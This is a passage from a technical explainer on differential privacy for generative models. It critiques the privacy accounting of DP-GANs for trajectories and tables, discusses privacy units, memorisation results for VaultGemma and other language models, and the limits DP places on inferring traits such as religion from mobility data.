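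By 2023, GANs were no longer the best choice, because a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD had a lower FID on every dataset in the comparison, including 21.1 against 170.8 on small photographs of faces. The epsilon reported for these results also leaves out the search for good settings, which would count against the privacy budget if the data were private.

### Noise on what the generator receives

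GS-WGAN instead trains the discriminator on real records without noise and adds noise to everything the discriminator passes to the generator. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this is enough because a data owner publishes only the generator and discards the discriminator.

What it passes on is a gradient for each fake record, which shows how the record would have to change to get a better score. By the chain rule, the generator's own gradient is a product of two factors:

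$$\nabla_{\theta} L \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla_{G(z)} L}_{\text{from the discriminator}} \cdot \underbrace{J_{\theta}\,G(z)}_{\text{from the generator}}$$

The second factor measures how the fake record changes with the generator's parameters $\theta$. It depends on the generator and the random input $z$, but not on real data, so only the first factor needs clipping and noise. For an MNIST image, the first factor has 784 numbers, one per pixel, no matter how large the generator is.

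Clipping distorts the gradients little here because of the loss function. With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues observed gradients with an average length of 12 and a wide spread, so clipping to a small $C$ would distort most of them. GS-WGAN uses the Wasserstein loss with a *gradient penalty*, an extra term that pushes these lengths towards 1. This let Chen and colleagues set $C = 1$ without searching for a good value.

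They state the privacy cost in terms of Rényi differential privacy, the later form of the moments accountant, which measures how far apart the output distributions $P$ and $Q$ on two neighbouring datasets are:

$$D_\lambda(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb E_{o\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}\right)^{\lambda}\right]$$

The number $\lambda > 1$ is called the order, and larger orders give more weight to outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than under the other. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a quantity with sensitivity $\Delta$ gives a bound of $\lambda\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ on the Rényi divergence. Bounds at the same order add up over the steps. A total bound of $r$ at order $\lambda$ implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP with $\varepsilon = r + \ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda-1)$.

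The paper's Theorem 4.1 puts the cost of one generator update at $2B\lambda/\sigma^2$ for a batch of $B$ fake records. The proof takes four steps:

1. Changing one real record may change the discriminator in any way at all. The clipped gradient for a given fake record can therefore change from any vector of length at most 1 to any other, for example from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$. Its sensitivity is 2.
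2. The cost for one fake record is $\lambda \cdot 2^2/(2\sigma^2) = 2\lambda/\sigma^2$.
3. The same discriminator scores all $B$ fake records, so one real record can affect all $B$ gradients. Each gradient has its own independent noise, so the costs add up to $2B\lambda/\sigma^2$.
4. Multiplying by the generator's factor and averaging over the batch is post-processing and costs nothing.

To reduce the privacy loss, GS-WGAN divides the MNIST training images among 1,000 discriminators and picks one discriminator at random for each generator update. An image can then influence an update only if its discriminator is picked. With a single discriminator, every image could influence every update, so there would be no such reduction.

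At a reported epsilon of 10, GS-WGAN cut the FID on MNIST from 179 to 61. A classifier trained on its digits reached 80% accuracy, compared with 84% for a non-private GAN and 99% for real images. That was a clear advance in 2020, but Bie and colleagues have since far surpassed it.

The epsilon itself is doubtful. Chen and colleagues list the settings that affect privacy as $\sigma = 1.07$, a sampling rate of 1/1,000 and 20,000 updates. They leave out the batch size $B$, although their theorem multiplies the privacy loss by it. With these settings, the sampling formula in the paper's appendix gives an epsilon of about 8 for a batch of one, about 55 for a batch of two, and almost two million for a batch of 32. The multiplication by $B$ has to come before the reduction for sampling, because a single draw picks the discriminator for the whole batch. Applying the reduction to each fake record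 separately and then adding the $B$ results would give a much smaller total, but the theorem does not justify it.

GS-WGAN also has a version for data that stays on users' devices. Each device keeps its own discriminator and sends out only noisy gradients, so the guarantee covers everything a user contributed and does not depend on trusting the central server. The reported epsilon for this version is 599, which is too high to meaningfully limit privacy loss.

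### Ordinary DP-SGD on the generator alone

Two trajectory GANs train the discriminator on real trips without noise, as GS-WGAN does, but then run ordinary DP-SGD on the generator and report the epsilon from the standard accountant. *Synthetic Trajectory Generation Through Convolutional Neural Networks* (Merhi, Buchholz and Kanhere, 2024) did this with a model later called ConvGAN, which arranges each trip as a small grid so that a network designed for images can process it. Buchholz and colleagues did the same with a second model, UNetGAN, in their 2025 study of the utility lost to DP.

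Merhi and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD is normally applied to the discriminator, but give two reasons for not doing so. Opacus, their DP-SGD library, did not support the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty that they wanted to use. Wasserstein training also takes about five discriminator steps for each generator step, so they expected that applying DP-SGD to the discriminator would require more noise in total. The 2025 study adds that a discriminator without noise keeps training stable. It argues that this does not weaken the privacy of the synthetic data, because the discriminator takes no part in generating them, but warns that the discriminator must stay secret. For the privacy guarantee, it cites the standard DP-SGD proofs.

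Those proofs do not apply to this arrangement. They show that DP-SGD protects the items whose gradients it clips one by one. These items are real records when DP-SGD trains a discriminator, but when it trains a generator they are fake records made from random numbers $z_1, \dots, z_B$, which need no protection. Alice's real trip is not among them, but it still affects the generator through the discriminator, which has learned from it and scores all $B$ fakes.

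Let $D$ be the discriminator after training on data that includes Alice's trip, and $D'$ the discriminator after training on the same data without it. Write $\bar g_i(D)$ for the generator's clipped gradient on the $i$-th fake when $D$ scores it. Then

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar g_i(D) - \sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar g_i(D') \Bigr\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{B} \bigl\lVert \bar g_i(D) - \bar g_i(D') \bigr\rVert \;\le\; 2BC .$$

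The sum reaches this limit if all the gradients have length $C$ and point one way under $D$ and the opposite way under $D'$. With $C = 1$ and three fakes, the sum could be $(3, 0)$ with Alice's trip and $(-3, 0)$ without it. It then shifts by 6, but the accountant's calculation and the noise are both based on a sensitivity of 1.

The table compares the three arrangements for one step, before any discount for sampling.

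| Where the noise goes | What one real record can change | Noise | Rényi cost at order $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, ordinary DP-SGD | the sum, by $C$ | $\sigma C$ on the sum | $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$ |
| Gradients sent to the generator (GS-WGAN) | each of $B$ gradients, by $2C$ | $\sigma C$ on each gradient | $2B\lambda/\sigma^2$ |
| Generator, ordinary DP-SGD | the sum, by up to $2BC$ | $\sigma C$ on the sum | up to $2B^2\lambda/\sigma^2$ |

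For the shortcut, the accountant uses the privacy loss in the first row, but the only available bound is in the last row and is $4B^2$ times as high. Merhi and colleagues increased their batch size from 64 to 640 for DP training. At that size, the sensitivity could be 1,280 times what the accountant assumes, and the privacy loss 1.6 million times. Adding enough noise to compensate would leave the generator nothing to learn from.

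The accountant's reduction in privacy loss for sampling is also invalid here, because it depends on a record having no influence on any step whose batch does not contain it. Once the discriminator has trained on Alice's trip, its parameters carry her influence into every later generator step, even when her trip is not in the batch.

Opacus does guard against the same problem inside a single network. *Batch normalisation*, a common component of image networks, rescales each record using averages over the whole batch, so one record can alter every other record's gradient. When Merhi and colleagues prepared their model for DP-SGD, Opacus automatically replaced these layers with a type that processes each record separately. But it has no comparable check for a second network that links all the gradients.

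The stated epsilon of 10 is unproven for both ConvGAN and UNetGAN. A proof would need a limit on how much one ride can change the discriminator's feedback. The standard proofs contain no such limit, because they assume that the data affects training only through the clipped and noisy gradients. Keeping the discriminator secret does not help, since the published generator was trained on its feedback. This does not show that either model leaks anyone's trips. The limit $2BC$ is a worst case, and one taxi ride among 1.25 million is very unlikely to reverse every gradient.

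The reasons for the shortcut are also weaker now. Bie and colleagues showed that extra discriminator steps per generator step need not weaken the privacy guarantee, and that they help a noisy discriminator. They used a standard GAN loss, which has no gradient penalty. Merhi and colleagues found that loss better for their model without DP, although the penalty version did better once they added noise to the generator.

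The gap also affects a comparison between model types. In the 2025 study, the diffusion model produced the best trajectories without DP, but the GAN did best with it. The diffusion model had noise on all its gradients, while the GAN had noise only on its generator, so the two did not offer the same protection at the same nominal epsilon. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that the GAN may have benefited from adding noise only to the generator, because the generator has about half as many parameters as the other models.

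### One GAN, both ways

*DTGAN* (Kunar, Birke and colleagues, 2021) presents a GAN for tables of personal data in two versions, one with the noise on the discriminator and one with the noise on the generator. Its analysis of the generator version follows GS-WGAN and counts the privacy loss from every fake record in the batch. The generator learns from three signals that depend on real data: the discriminator's score; an *information loss*, which compares average features of real and fake records; and a *classification loss*, which comes from a separate classifier trained on real records. Each signal adds $2\lambda/\sigma^2$ to the privacy loss per fake record, so an update with $B$ fakes adds $6B\lambda/\sigma^2$, far more than the standard accountant would count.

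The analysis of the discriminator version is too strict in one respect and too lenient in two others. Kunar and colleagues count a privacy loss of $2B\lambda/\sigma^2$ per update there too, but the factor $B$ is unnecessary because each real record contributes to only one of the $B$ gradients. However, they add no noise to the gradient penalty, which depends on the real data because it measures the discriminator's slope at points between a real record and a fake one. This part of the discriminator's update is therefore unprotected. The analysis also leaves out the information loss and the classification loss, which both give the generator information about the real data without going through the noisy discriminator, so post-processing does not cover them.

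In tests on three datasets, the discriminator version was generally more useful. At an epsilon of 1, classifiers trained on its output scored 0.34 lower on F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) than classifiers trained on real data, compared with 0.45 lower for the generator version. Kunar and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator version's many discriminators, each of which sees only a small part of the data. The generator version, however, preserved correlations between columns better. Because of the gaps in the privacy accounting, the experiment does not establish which version is more useful at equal privacy.

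### Trajectory GANs with "DP" in their names

Two earlier trajectory GANs from 2022, DP-TrajGAN and LGAN-DP, have "DP", for differential privacy, in their names. Merhi and colleagues list both among the deep-learning generators proposed for trajectories, but they report, citing the 2024 survey by Buchholz and others, that no existing generator of this kind provides a strong formal guarantee such as DP.

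The survey's warning about access to raw data through side channels matters especially for GANs. A discriminator needs real trips to compare with the generated ones. If it trains on the original trips without noise, noise added elsewhere in the system does not protect them, and the generator learns from a network trained on the raw data.

Faulty proofs are also common in trajectory privacy outside deep learning. Buchholz and colleagues describe several methods that count how often each sequence of locations occurs and add noise only to the counts of sequences that someone travelled. All other counts stay at exactly zero, so a non-zero count can reveal a single person's trip, as the grid cell of the remote farmhouse did.

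Another group of methods misuses the *exponential mechanism*, a DP tool that picks an option at random from a list, favouring the better ones. Its privacy proof requires a list that does not depend on the private data. These methods build the list from the real trips, so removing one person can make some options impossible. The error appeared in early, influential papers, and later ones repeated it.

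## Sequence models: what counts as one person's data

DP-SGD hides the presence of one record. In a dataset of handwritten digits, a record is one image. But a person's movements or writings form a long sequence, which engineers have to divide into records. The same epsilon protects very different things depending on how they divide it.

### One gradient per record

Recurrent networks and transformers learn by predicting each element of a sequence from the elements before it. For a trajectory or text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ the loss is

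$$\ell(\theta, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The network uses the same parameters at every position, so the gradient of a sequence is a sum of $L$ contributions. DP-SGD adds them up and then clips the total to norm $C$. A trip of 200 points can then move the parameters no further than a trip of 20, and the guarantee covers the whole trip. Clipping each point's contribution separately would let a trip of 200 points shift the sum by up to $200C$, which is too much for noise scaled to $C$ to hide. That noise would not reliably hide a single point either, because each point also affects the predictions of all later ones.

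A diffusion model processes the whole trajectory at once, and its error over that trajectory gives one gradient to clip. In their 2025 study, Buchholz and colleagues trained DiffTraj, a diffusion model for trajectories, this way.

Language models usually train on fixed-length pieces of text, each of which is one record. A long document is split across several records, and several short documents may share one, so a record does not correspond to a single document or person.

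### One week of movements

Suppose Alice's phone records 14 trips in a week, each with 100 points. Ten are commutes, two are to and from the mosque on Friday, and two are to and from a clinic on Saturday.

| Unit of privacy | What the guarantee hides | What it can leave visible |
|---|---|---|
| Location | one of the 1,400 points | the neighbouring points on the same street |
| Window of ten points | ten points in a row, such as her arrival at the clinic | the rest of the way there, and the way home |
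| Trajectory | one trip, such as Friday's trip to the mosque | the trip back, and the same trip a week later |
| User | all 14 trips and those of every other week | habits she shares with many other people |

Protecting single locations is appealing because a smaller unit needs less noise. But the points of a trip are closely correlated, and attackers have used this to reconstruct trips from the output of two mechanisms that add noise to each point separately. The mechanisms' proofs still hold, because they cover only one point at a time. In their 2024 survey, Buchholz and colleagues therefore advise against using single locations as the unit for trajectories. Windows suit events that span several points, such as a hospital visit. A window of one point is the same as the location level, and a window as long as the longest trip is the same as the trajectory level.

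The survey recommends protection at the trajectory level as a compromise between privacy and usefulness, and unmodified DP-SGD provides it. The survey also warns about places that recur in many of a person's trips, such as home or work. A mosque that Alice visits every Friday is another such place.

### The GeoLife numbers

Trajectory-level and user-level privacy can differ greatly, as GeoLife, a public collection of GPS tracks, shows. The version that Buchholz and colleagues used has 69,504 trajectories from at most 182 people, an average of at least 382 each. They trained on four fifths of the data, or about 55,600 trajectories, with an epsilon of 10 and $\delta = 1/n^{1.1}$, about 6 in a million. The training set contains an average of about 306 trajectories per person.

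Removing all of one person's trips means moving through a chain of neighbouring datasets, one trip at a time. Let $D_0$ be the full dataset and $D_2$ the same data without two of her trips. Applying the definition of DP twice gives

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\bigl(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+\delta\bigr)+\delta \;=\; e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

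For $m$ trips, the same argument yields

$$\varepsilon_m = m\,\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_m = \delta\,\frac{e^{m\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Epsilon grows linearly with the number of trips, reaching about 3,060 for 306 trips. Delta grows exponentially, from 0.13 for two trips to about 2,900 for three. Since no probability exceeds 1, every algorithm satisfies the DP inequality once delta reaches 1, even one that publishes the raw data. The general formula therefore gives no guarantee to a person with three or more trips in the training set.

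This formula holds for any DP algorithm, so an accountant designed for DP-SGD can give a tighter bound. Over a long run, training resembles a single noisy measurement that one record can shift by a fixed number of standard deviations. An epsilon of 10 at this delta corresponds to a shift of about 2 standard deviations. If all of a person's gradients point the same way, $m$ trips shift the measurement by about $2m$ standard deviations. The last two columns of the table follow from this approximation.

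| Trips by one person | General formula: epsilon | General formula: delta | Gaussian accounting: epsilon at the original delta | Members the best attack can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.000006 | 10 | 36% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.13 | 24 | 95% |
| 3 | 30 | above 1 | 42 | 99.98% |
| 52 | 520 | above 1 | about 5,700 | practically all |
| 306 | 3,060 | above 1 | about 180,000 | practically all |

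At three trips, the Gaussian epsilon of 42 is higher than the general formula's 30, but it comes with a small delta, so the bound is still meaningful. The guarantee therefore weakens after one or two trips.

These worst cases assume that the attacker sees every noisy gradient and that the gradients of a person's trips all have the maximum length and the same direction. The gradients from commutes and clinic visits would point in different directions and partly cancel. Weekly visits to one place of worship come closer to the worst case, because they produce 52 nearly identical trips a year, whose gradients reinforce one another.

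### Making the person the record

The remedy is to clip once per person, as Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google did in 2018 when they trained recurrent networks for next-word prediction. Each step samples random users instead of records and clips one combined update per user, but otherwise works like ordinary DP-SGD. The limit on how far a user can shift the sum is then the same for someone with 306 trips as for someone with one, and epsilon applies directly to the person.

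Treating each user as one record leaves far fewer records. Even if all 182 GeoLife users took part in every step, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of $\sigma C/182$. With trips as records, it could be as low as $\sigma C/55{,}600$, about 300 times less. User-level noise is tolerable for a keyboard app with millions of users, but hardly so for a research dataset with fewer than 200 people.

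A data holder can also limit how many records each person contributes, as Ponomareva and colleagues do when preparing data. A limit of ten trips per person would keep $m$ small, but it would leave GeoLife with at most 1,820 of its nearly 70,000 trips.

### VaultGemma and its 1,024 tokens

Developers of general language models cannot reliably tell which texts on the web come from the same person, so they apply the privacy guarantee to pieces of text instead. The best-documented example is VaultGemma, a transformer with one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the data mixture used for an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. That mixture contains 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. The guarantee is an epsilon of at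 most 2.0 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Such a low epsilon was practical because the batches were very large. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, so the noise in the average had a standard deviation of about a millionth of the clipping norm. The team also avoided the common mismatch between shuffled batches and a privacy accountant that assumes Poisson sampling, by drawing the batches at random and padding or trimming them to a fixed size.

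The weak point is the unit, because the guarantee counts every copy of a sequence as a separate record. The team drew documents from good sources more often, up to seven times each. For seven copies of a sequence, the general formula gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of 2 in 100,000. The delta passes 1 at 13 sequences, or about 13,000 tokens, which is roughly 10,000 words of English. Many people have written more than that in a blog or a forum.

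Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can in general supply a fact that many sequences bear on. They add that user-level DP would be better wherever the data can be matched to users. By their account, one forum post in which Alice mentions her faith would leave almost no trace in the model, but years of posts about her congregation could leave a clear one.

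Training with this guarantee makes the model considerably less accurate. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
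| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That estimate is generous for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by nearly nine points. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which tests recall of individual facts, the kind of information the noise is most likely to remove.

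To test for memorisation, the team drew about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model never did, even when the team counted continuations that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text.

A random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which the guarantee covers best. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. The rate was 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe but twice as many parameters, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size as VaultGemma. One of the passages was a long random-looking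 code, which a model would be very unlikely to guess. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count how often it contained each passage. Their result is still what one would expect from a sequence-level guarantee, and does not contradict it. They also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 attempts it gave details of a real person that they could confirm on the web, but they acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation.

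### Equal epsilons, different memories

Even with the unit fixed, epsilon does not determine how much a model memorises. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models (continued training finished models on new data) many times with DP-SGD. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate (the step size $\eta$), adjusting the noise each time to reach the same epsilon and delta. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement, to exclude any that seemed private only because they had learned nothing.

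In one set of experiments, Hu and colleagues used two versions of GPT-2 and 33,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron, with phone numbers and similar details as the secrets. Their main measure was the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio means the model itself must store much of the secret. In the other set, they trained two Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors and counted how often each model could name an author's genre, which is a small case of attribute inference.

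At an epsilon of 8, one configuration of the smaller Llama model revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed very few. This spread grew with epsilon, model size and the amount of data. Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased memorisation, and engineers choose these settings to make DP models more accurate. For a fixed amount of computation, however, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation.

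The privacy unit again explains part of the spread, which was widest on a dataset in which paraphrasing had multiplied the author profiles by four. If epsilon is 8 for one record, linear scaling gives 32 for a fact that occurs in four records, and at that level the guarantee allows almost anything. But repetition cannot explain why two models trained on identical data differ so much. Hu and colleagues suggest that the final models may have different true epsilons below the common limit, or different curves of epsilon and delta that meet at the reported pair. They tested the first idea with an audit that estimates a lower limit on the true epsilon, and found almost no correlation between that estimate and memorisation (−0.13), so either the audit is too weak or the idea is wrong.

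A model with an epsilon of 4 may fail a test for leaked phone numbers even if another model with an epsilon of 8 passes it. This is awkward for a regulator, because both models need testing.

### How often a fact must recur

Sinha and McKenna don't say how many sequences count as "many". Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, looked for the threshold by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. They trained for 15 passes through the data, and each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without DP, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At 13 or below, it learned none, even those it had seen 900 times in total.

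This seems to conflict with VaultGemma's ability to complete repeated passages at an epsilon of 2. Batch size probably explains the difference. The invented facts add up to about 580 sentences per pass, so the noise is spread over a few hundred records at most, compared with half a million for VaultGemma. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may also occur far more often on the web. The number of repetitions that makes a fact learnable therefore depends on the size of the training run as well as on epsilon, so people whose details are in a large model's training data should not rely on a threshold measured on a small model.

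Ramesh and colleagues were mainly interested in what a model writes when it has failed to learn a fact. They fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with a privacy unit of 512 tokens, and had it write articles for given titles. A program split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article.

| Model | Correct claims on AI topics | Correct claims on science topics |
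|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| VaultGemma, epsilon 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, no DP | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, no DP | 27.7% | 39.1% |

When the models trained with DP lacked a fact, they made false claims instead of leaving it out. Noise flattens the probabilities of the next token, which makes wrong words more likely. On science topics, VaultGemma did only about as well as GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably seen the articles in training and GPT-2 is older than all of them. In the better half of a sample of GPT-J's articles on AI, human readers found support in the source for 54% of the claims when the model was trained without DP and 32% when it was trained at an epsilon of 16.

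A false statement about a person in synthetic text reveals nothing true about them, but a reader cannot tell it from a true one, and naming the wrong religion can harm someone as much as revealing their real one.

### Pretraining data

Most developers of private language models start with a model trained without DP on public text and apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on private records. The guarantee covers only those private records. If the original model memorised someone's address from a web page, the synthetic text may contain that address at any epsilon. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, especially when anyone can download its parameters and search them for traces of its training data.

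Fine-tuning with DP does not remove information the model learned in its original training. When Ramesh and colleagues asked GPT-J about Wikipedia articles from its original training data, its answers were about equally accurate whether or not the fine-tuning used DP. There is no reason to expect DP noise to selectively erase private details.

The original training data may also affect how much the private records leak. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models trained on the Pile with various kinds of text, then ran membership inference attacks. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random record used in fine-tuning higher than a random record that wasn't; guessing gives 0.5. With Pythia 1B, a small open model, and an epsilon of 8, their strongest attack reached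 an average AUC of 0.78 on text resembling the Pile and 0.73 on dialogues and German articles, which differ from it. Pile text that the model had not seen before fine-tuning leaked as much as text it had seen.

Marek and colleagues conclude that private data is more at risk the closer it is to the pretraining data, but the pattern does not hold for every fine-tuning method. When they trained only the model's last layer, the attack scored higher on text unlike the pretraining data (0.87) than on text close to it (0.70).

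At an epsilon of 0.1, the definition of DP limits the AUC to about 0.53, or 0.55 if including one record means leaving out another, but the strongest attack's reported averages are 0.64 and 0.61. If the guarantee held, the excess must have another source. It may come from the second model that the attack compares with the target, which was trained on a different part of the same data. A simpler attack in the same study stayed within the limit, with an AUC of 0.51. At an epsilon of 8, it reached 0.55 on similar text and 0.51 on different text, which supports the main conclusion, but the effect is small.

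Trajectory generators such as DiffTraj avoid this problem when they are trained only on the private trips. Their second source of leakage is the input they receive during generation.

### Conditional inputs

The most realistic trajectory generators need inputs taken from real trips, and the DP-SGD guarantee does not cover those inputs. For every synthetic trip, DiffTraj can take eight figures from a real one: departure time, distance, duration, number of points, average distance between points, average speed, and the map cells where the trip starts and ends. LSTM-TrajGAN, an earlier GAN, takes an entire encoded trajectory and can nearly copy it.

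If the eight figures describe Alice's trip on Friday, they contain the time and the locations of her office and the mosque. The generator generates a synthetic route between the two places, which is the least sensitive part of the trip.

Buchholz and colleagues distinguish four *threat models*, according to which of the two sources has a guarantee.

| Threat model | Trips used in training | Trips used as conditional input | Where it may be enough |
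|---|---|---|---|
| A | no guarantee | no guarantee | low-risk data |
| B | DP-SGD | no guarantee | the inputs are public or invented |
| C | no guarantee | DP, or no inputs at all | the training data is public |
| D | DP-SGD | DP, or no inputs at all | both are private |

A generator that works without conditional inputs meets the second requirement automatically. For the others, Buchholz and colleagues designed a noisy summary of the input, which they call a DP embedding:

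1. Fix a number $m$ in advance and draw $m$ trips at random from a set that played no part in training.
2. Compress each trip $x$ to eight numbers $f(x)$ with a single network layer.
3. Shrink the eight numbers, if necessary, until their absolute values add up to at most $C = 1$.
4. Add independent noise to each number from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $e^{-|y|/\lambda}$, with $\lambda = 2C/\varepsilon$.
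5. Expand the result to the 512 numbers that the generator expects.

Replacing one trip with another changes its eight numbers by at most $2C$ in total, so the probability of any noisy result changes by a factor of at most $e^{2C/\lambda} = e^{\varepsilon}$, and delta is zero. The expansion and the generator only process that noisy result, so they don't weaken the guarantee. Drawing only $m$ of the $n$ available trips strengthens the guarantee by the same formula as random batches do in DP-SGD, with $q = m/n$.

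Buchholz and colleagues generated 3,000 trips per test but reported the figure for $m = n$ to be conservative. With an epsilon of 10, the formula gives about 5.4 for the Porto taxi data and 8.5 for the smaller GeoLife dataset.

The noise is considerable even at an epsilon of 10. If the eight numbers share the permitted total equally, each has a size of 0.125, while the noise has an average size of 0.2. The embedding therefore retains little of the original trip, and it helped mainly by stabilising GANs and models trained on little data.

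The two privacy guarantees in threat model D do not combine into a single epsilon, because the training guarantee concerns adding or removing a trip, while the embedding's guarantee concerns replacing one. For the GAN, the training guarantee is unproven because only the generator received noise.

The analysis treats the training trips and the input trips as separate data, but the same person can have trips in both. If the split ignores who made each trip, an average GeoLife user has about 76 trips among the possible inputs. If the generator uses all of them, the linear bound for that person is an epsilon of about 760, in addition to the thousands from training.

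## Theorems on inference: why religion and politics fall outside the guarantee

Suppose an agency avoids every mistake described so far. It adds the noise to the right network, treats everything one person contributed as a single record, and gives the generator no real trips as input. Its privacy proof is then sound, but an employer may still be able to make a good guess at Alice's religion from the synthetic data.

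### Beliefs with and without one record

In the Bayesian reading of DP, an observer ends up with nearly the same beliefs about Alice whether the algorithm used her real record or a blank one. Kasiviswanathan and Smith proved this for observers with any prior beliefs, and for pure DP, where $\delta = 0$, the argument is short. Take any statement, such as "Alice is Muslim". By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds on it after seeing output $t$ are

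$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ \text{true}} \Pr[M(x)=t]\; b(x)}{\sum_{x:\ \text{false}} \Pr[M(x)=t]\; b(x)},$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that the observer gave to database $x$ beforehand. Replacing Alice's record with a blank changes each $\Pr[M(x)=t]$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At worst, the numerator grows by that factor and the denominator shrinks by it, so the odds change by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. At an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is 1.22, and the two beliefs differ by at most 5 percentage points. At an epsilon of 1 they can differ by 46 points, and at 10 by almost 100.

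DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, so its delta is not zero, and the theorem for that case is much weaker. With probability at least $1 - 4\sqrt{n\delta}$, it bounds the difference in beliefs by $e^{3\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\sqrt{n\delta}$ for all $n$ people at once. Once epsilon passes 0.23, this bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. Delta must also be far smaller than usual for the theorem to be useful. For the Porto taxi data, where delta is about 2 in 10 million, $4\sqrt{n\delta}$ is about 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Reducing that value to 1% would take a delta of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The theorem is this weak because it has to cover every record simultaneously, so its failure here is not evidence of a leak.

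With Gaussian noise, the promise can also fail for an observer whose beliefs exclude the truth. Kasiviswanathan and Smith report a counterexample by Dwork and McSherry that works roughly as follows. A manager is certain that nobody stops on a particular block on Fridays, except possibly Alice. The agency then publishes a noisy count of 395. That is far from both counts he considers possible, but slightly closer to one than to zero. With noise suited to an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, this slight difference multiplies his odds that Alice was there by more than a trillion. If he knew that the agency had blanked her record, the count would not have changed his odds.

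### The Friday example

How much an observer can learn without Alice's record is easy to calculate. Take a town of 10,000 residents, of whom 5% are Muslim. On Fridays at midday, 60% of the Muslims and 1% of the others stop on a block with a mosque. That makes 300 Muslim visitors and 95 others. If the employer sees Alice there at that time and knows nothing else about her, the probability that she is Muslim is

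$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = \frac{300}{395} \approx 76\%.$$

| What the employer knows | Probability that Alice is Muslim |
|---|---|
| Only the share of Muslims in the town | 5.00% |
| The Friday pattern and the sighting, with Alice's record in the data | 75.95% |
| The same, after the agency deletes her record | 75.89% |

The pattern and the sighting together raise the probability by 71 percentage points. DP limits only the 0.06 of a point that comes from Alice's own record.

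As with the tram riders, adding noise to the counts changes little. At an epsilon of 0.1, the employer's estimate would typically be off by about 3 points. DP-SGD behaves similarly. With a noise multiplier of 4, one person's clipped gradient is at most a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise. If all 300 Muslim visitors are in the batch and their gradients point the same way, their sum can reach 75 standard deviations. A generator trained with user-level DP can therefore learn the pattern while hiding each person who contributed to it.

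The data need not mention religion. Suppose that 1% of residents, or 100 people, stop on the block at midday on other weekdays. The synthetic trips then show about 100 stops on each of those days and 395 on a Friday. The employer finds the mosque on a map and attributes the 295 extra stops to Friday prayers. His estimate is then 295 in 395, or about 75%, almost the same as before.

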